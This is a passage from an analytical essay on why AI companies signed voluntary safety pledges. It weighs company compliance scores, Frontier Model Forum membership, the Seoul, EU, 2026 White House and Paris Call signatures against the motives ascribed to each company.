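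The cost of refusing matters as much as the cost of signing. If no other company had joined, Birch might lose only $2 million by refusing, and it would turn down even the easy pledge. Once six competitors have agreed, refusing costs $10 million, so Birch signs even though its leaders have not changed their minds. This is one advantage of announcing all the signatories at once. A government that could impose a $60 million penalty for refusing would get both companies to sign the strict pledge, but again would learn nothing about what they believe.

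For example, suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be convinced or unconvinced. If 99% of convinced companies and 95% of unconvinced ones would sign the easy pledge, a signature raises the probability that the company is convinced from 50% to about 51%. If 90% of convinced companies and 20% of unconvinced ones would sign the strict pledge, a signature raises it from 50% to about 82%.

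The extinction statement was better evidence of its signatories' beliefs than the White House commitments were, even though it did not commit them to do anything. An executive who thought the danger absurd could not honestly sign the statement, but could honestly sign the commitments, which required companies to test certain future models, not to believe those models were dangerous. The statement was still imperfect evidence, because warning about a technology's power can also advertise it.

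There is no public list of the companies the White House asked to sign, which makes it hard to judge how much the signatures show about what the companies believed. If every company that was asked agreed, the signatures are almost no evidence of belief. They are slightly better evidence of conviction if several sceptical companies declined in private, because the companies that signed were then more willing than average.

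## Does what the companies did afterwards fit the motives ascribed to them?

Researchers have scored all sixteen signatories on how well they kept the White House commitments, and these scores are a first test of the motives suggested so far. The companies have also repeatedly had to decide whether to join an industry group or accept another set of promises, and by 2026 their choices differed considerably.

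### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: secure storage, an insider-threat detection programme, and limits on staff access to the weights. The team searched the companies' own papers, policies and websites for evidence published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. It gave a point only where a company had documented what it did.

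Two members of the team separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team discussed the rest until it settled on a score. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments and doubt about how they applied to each company.

| Company | Signed | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming | Protecting weights | Public reporting |
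|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
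| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 46.7% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% | 33% | 0% | 71% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40.0% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% | 33% | 0% | 57% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

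Palantir's result is doubtful because the paper contradicts itself. Palantir has all three points for protecting weights in the detailed tables, but the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero on that commitment. The average score for protecting weights is 22.9% with those points, as in the body of the paper, and 17% without them, as in the abstract. Leaving them out also lowers Palantir's overall score to 36.7%. Scale AI also has two overall scores, 40% in a table and 36.7% in the text. The table above uses the higher score for both companies because only those scores match the paper's overall average of 53.3%.

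The July signatories scored 69.0% on average and the September signatories 44.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. These findings overlap almost completely, because the six were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored below the September average, and without it the July average would have been 74.4%.

Signing early therefore doesn't explain the high scores very well. A company with frontier models, a large safety team and people to write up its work could score well no matter when it signed, and Inflection had lost most of its staff nine months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues similarly suspected that the first group's ordinary business practices fit the commitments better.

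The scores also provide a rough test of whether belief in extreme risk made a difference. The six companies with a leader on the 2023 extinction statement averaged 64.4%, against 46.7% for the other ten. But most of that gap comes from comparing large developers with companies like Palantir and Adobe. Among the July signatories alone, the five with a leader on the statement averaged 70.0%, while Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Leaving out Inflection raises the 70.0% average to 78.3%, but the comparison then rests on only six companies.

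Two individual indicators separate the companies more clearly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list, from weapons to a model copying itself. They were also the only two to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. A company worried about catastrophe would do both, and most customers ask for neither. Google and Microsoft, whose leaders had also signed the extinction statement, scored on neither indicator.

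### Company by company

Meta earned two of the three points for red-teaming, as many as Google and more than Microsoft, a respectable result for a company whose spokesman had called the warnings exaggerated. It earned nothing for protecting weights, but at least nine other companies also scored zero, so the score is weak evidence that Meta didn't take that promise seriously. Meta also had a commercial reason to guard its unreleased weights, whether or not it described how it did so.

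Meta had also claimed that it was keeping its promise to share information because it published material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this, because they gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Meta still earned three of the four points for that commitment, the same as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Amazon scored very well on public reporting, the kind of document a business customer reads before buying. It scored badly on red-teaming, where it earned a point for testing by its own staff but none for using outsiders or covering all the listed dangers. Like its public statements, these scores fit a company that wanted mainly to reassure its customers. But part of the weakness in red-teaming may have been temporary or due to incomplete documentation. In a later report on its Nova models under the G7 code, Amazon wrote that third parties also helped to red-team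 its frontier models.

Microsoft scored no better than Amazon on red-teaming. In July 2023 it had promised that outside experts would test any new, highly capable model it trained, but that promise did not cover the less capable models it was making at the time, so the score does not show that Microsoft broke it. Microsoft had made more promises than Meta, but the score shows that it had not yet published more testing.

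Inflection had the oddest results, scoring zero for red-teaming even though it and Google were the only companies to earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team. Inflection probably earned that point because its October 2023 policy let such a team stop a launch. Most of the people who wrote and applied the policy had since left, but the document was still public and counted towards the score.

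Several of the September signatories did the most to keep promises that suited their products. As a group, the September signatories averaged 61% on public reporting and 21% on red-teaming, compared with 76% and 57% for the July signatories. Salesforce had spent millions of dollars on bug bounties but received no points for them because it had not specified that they covered its AI systems. Adobe got full marks for labelling, the promise it had wanted most, but so did thirteen other companies, including several that had nothing to label.

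Those companies got four points without doing anything, the same total Apple earned across all 30 indicators. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, was the only company with audio and image models to score zero on labelling.

### Why a high score is weak evidence of motive

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that publishes its model's strengths to attract customers earns the same point as one that publishes them out of duty. All sixteen companies earned that point, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. Some companies may have scored zero for protecting model weights because they kept their precautions secret, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft described some of theirs without giving attackers obvious help.

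Each indicator also counts equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewarding outsiders who find flaws has two, so a company can raise its score much more by writing thorough documents than by paying bounties.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. The study did not score them before July 2023 or compare them with developers that stayed out, such as Mistral or xAI. OpenAI already red-teamed its models and published system cards, so it probably would have earned some of its 25 points without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges require a public report within a set period, such as six months, partly to show what companies had changed. About half of the signatories had published some account of how they were keeping the commitments, and the researchers singled out Anthropic's web page, which matches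 each of its promises to particular actions.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review avoided one of these problems by asking the companies directly. A year after the White House event, she wrote to the seven July signatories, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws or reporting to the public. Inflection did not reply, possibly because it no longer had anyone whose job was to answer.

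At about the same time, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gave a harsher assessment, calling adherence "patchy". Both checks support the later scores, but neither shows whether a company never meant its promise or meant it and then found it inconvenient.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul summit

Decisions about joining new groups and signing new texts are easier to interpret because companies could say no. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House event. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024.

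Meta and Amazon may have joined the Frontier Model Forum late because they did not meet its requirements earlier, though their delay might also suggest that the two companies least worried about catastrophe were the least interested in working on it. The Forum required members to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making them safer. In July 2023 Meta was insisting that Llama 2 was not a frontier model, and Amazon had not fully released its Titan text models, so either company might have been turned away even if it had wanted to join. By May 2024 Meta was openly pursuing general intelligence.

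Meta and Amazon described the Forum much as they had described the White House commitments. Clegg said that Meta wanted "a safer and open AI ecosystem", and Amazon's David Zapolsky promised "experiences our customers trust". Neither mentioned weapons or loss of control. Still, joining the Forum went a little beyond what the companies had promised, because the second commitment only required them to join some forum for sharing information. Wang and colleagues counted membership of a US AI Safety Institute consortium as meeting this requirement, and all sixteen signatories belonged to it.

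In the same month, sixteen companies from several countries accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These were stricter than the White House commitments. Each company promised to set its own limit in advance for how much severe risk was tolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that limit.

All seven July signatories also signed in Seoul. Any company that had accepted the White House commitments only because they required so little had a good opportunity to drop out then, and none did. Meta's acceptance is the most informative, because Meta had played down severe dangers in 2023. It later used the kind of framework the Seoul text called for, and under it judged Muse Spark to be a probable high risk without safeguards.

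Other Seoul signatures are much weaker evidence of motive. Inflection signed two months after losing most of its staff, when it had almost no prospect of building a model that could reach such a level. Cohere signed despite its scorn for talk of extinction, and IBM was the only other September signatory to join. The other six September signatories mostly did not build frontier models, and the organisers may not have approached them.

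All seven July signatories also joined a 2024 agreement on deceptive AI content in elections, a danger that sceptics took seriously. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists them along with Adobe, IBM and Stability AI. Inflection had asked for a ban on AI in electioneering in July 2023, so on this issue its later conduct matched what it had said it wanted.

### Meta and the European code

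The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was a harder test because it was tied to a law, the AI Act. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, who had replaced Clegg as head of global affairs that January, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Copyright may have been part of the reason, since the White House commitments had not covered it and Meta was facing lawsuits over its training data. But Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so Meta could have accepted the safety rules without the rest.

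Although Meta refused the code, it still has to comply with the AI Act and must find another way to prove that it does. Open weights would not have spared Meta the strictest duties either. Constantin explains that the Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not if it classes them as carrying systemic risk, as it does frontier models.

Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits the view that it accepted the 2023 pledge because it could interpret the promises itself, since European officials would have had a say in what the code required. Amazon's signature is harder to interpret. As a seller of cloud services, Amazon has an obvious interest in satisfying European regulators, but if it had joined the White House event mainly to discourage regulation, it would have had little reason to help the European code work.

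### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

Four of the July 2023 signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also accepted the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but that their companies did not sign.

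The accord was a page long and had no penalties or timetable. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. In these respects it was much like the 2023 commitments.

Mark Zuckerberg was reportedly the main author of Trump's AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. According to Stan's summary of Gold's reporting, Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson, and their conversation led him to circulate a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then helped win over the other guests.

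About six weeks earlier, in a phone call with Trump, Zuckerberg had objected to a proposed national AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relayed a report that he did not ask Trump to scrap the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach.

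Together these reports are the strongest evidence that Meta saw voluntary pledges as an alternative to official control, a motive that can only be inferred for 2023. But they rely on anonymous sources, and the accord itself left open the possibility that its steps might later become law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

There is no public explanation of why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. Brad Smith complained two weeks later that voluntary pledges were no longer enough, which could be Microsoft's reason. According to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), Amazon had called for tough testing of AI only eleven days before the lunch, so it probably did not object to outside checks.

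On 9 November, Microsoft signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France organised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted ten companies and noted that Google and Meta were not among them. Amazon is also missing from the list in the Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

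Developers that signed in Paris promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The promise of outside testing was weaker because it applied only "where appropriate". Stanciuc reported a French safety group's complaint that the declaration lacked teeth, but the declaration gave governments a much larger role than the text Zuckerberg had drafted.

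The declaration posed little threat to a company defending open weights. Its signatories acknowledged that people can remove a model's safeguards, but in the same sentence they called for preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Hugging Face and Mistral, which depend on open models far more than Meta does, signed it. Meta may not have been asked to sign, but if it declined, its commitment to openness is a poor explanation.

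Cohere's signature shows why it is risky to infer companies' beliefs from these lists. In 2023 it told American senators that fear of extinction was a convenient distraction, yet the Paris text it signed names loss of control as a risk that developers should help to manage. Cohere may have changed its mind, but it may also have had other reasons to sign, since it is a Canadian company that sells to governments and Canada's prime minister signed too.

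The choices of the seven July signatories since 2023 look like this:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul, May 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Founder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
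| Amazon | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | Not a member at the end of 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |

### Predictions and results

A proposed motive is more believable if it also predicts what the company did next. The table lists the main motives suggested for signing the 2023 pledges and the later conduct we would expect from each.

| Motive | What it predicts | What happened | Fit |
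|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Tests for all the severe dangers, and support for stricter texts | The only two to show such tests by the end of 2024; signed every later text | Good |
| Desire for binding rules (Microsoft) | Support for texts that give officials a role, less interest in those that don't | Signed in Brussels and Paris, not at the White House in 2026 | Good |
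| Defence of open weights (Meta) | Acceptance of any text that leaves open release alone | Absent from Paris, though the text defended open weights | Poor |
| Avoidance of official control (Meta) | Acceptance of voluntary promises, resistance to enforceable ones | Refused the EU code, objected to a US regulator, drafted a voluntary accord | Good |
| Reassurance of business customers (Amazon) | Thorough public documents, and a signature on most pledges | High score for reporting; signed neither text in 2026 | Mixed |
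| Recognition and a voice in policy (Inflection) | Continued activity while it wanted influence | Signed in Seoul, then largely disappeared from the field | Mixed |
| Sales and standing in Washington (September signatories) | Effort on the promises closest to their products | Far higher scores for reporting than for red-teaming | Good, but weak evidence |
| Pressure from the president (all) | No refusals, and no more work than necessary | Two companies stayed out of the 2026 accord; several did more than they had to | Poor |

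The September signatories' conduct fits the motives ascribed to them, but that proves little, because a company that makes photo software or manages customer records would neglect tests for weapons risks whatever its reason for signing. The tests Anthropic and OpenAI ran are stronger evidence of motive, since they cost money and might have turned up something embarrassing. But both companies sell their models partly on trust, and each gains if governments think of it as the responsible developer.

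Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the 2026 accord, but this is weaker evidence against the pressure explanation than it looks. A different president presented that accord at a lunch, after other companies had written it, whereas in 2023 the White House itself had negotiated with the companies for weeks. The 2026 episode does show that a large technology company can have lunch with the president and leave without signing.

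Amazon's record is the hardest to reconcile with any single motive. A company that wanted to reassure its customers could easily have signed both texts in 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But another pledge may no longer have been worth much to Amazon, which by then had its own safety framework, a European code to cite and several years of documents to show nervous buyers.

A company's reasons can also change in three years. Meta may have become more opposed to a regulator once it began selling access to its models. Clegg had also left, and Zuckerberg was dealing with the White House himself. Zuckerberg's conduct in 2026 makes it more likely that Meta wanted to avoid official control in 2023, but does not prove it.

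Inflection is an extreme case because Mustafa Suleyman, who best explained why it signed, moved to Microsoft. In 2023 he wanted outside audits of the size of each developer's latest model. In September 2026, as head of Microsoft's AI business, he was still asking for something similar. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were.
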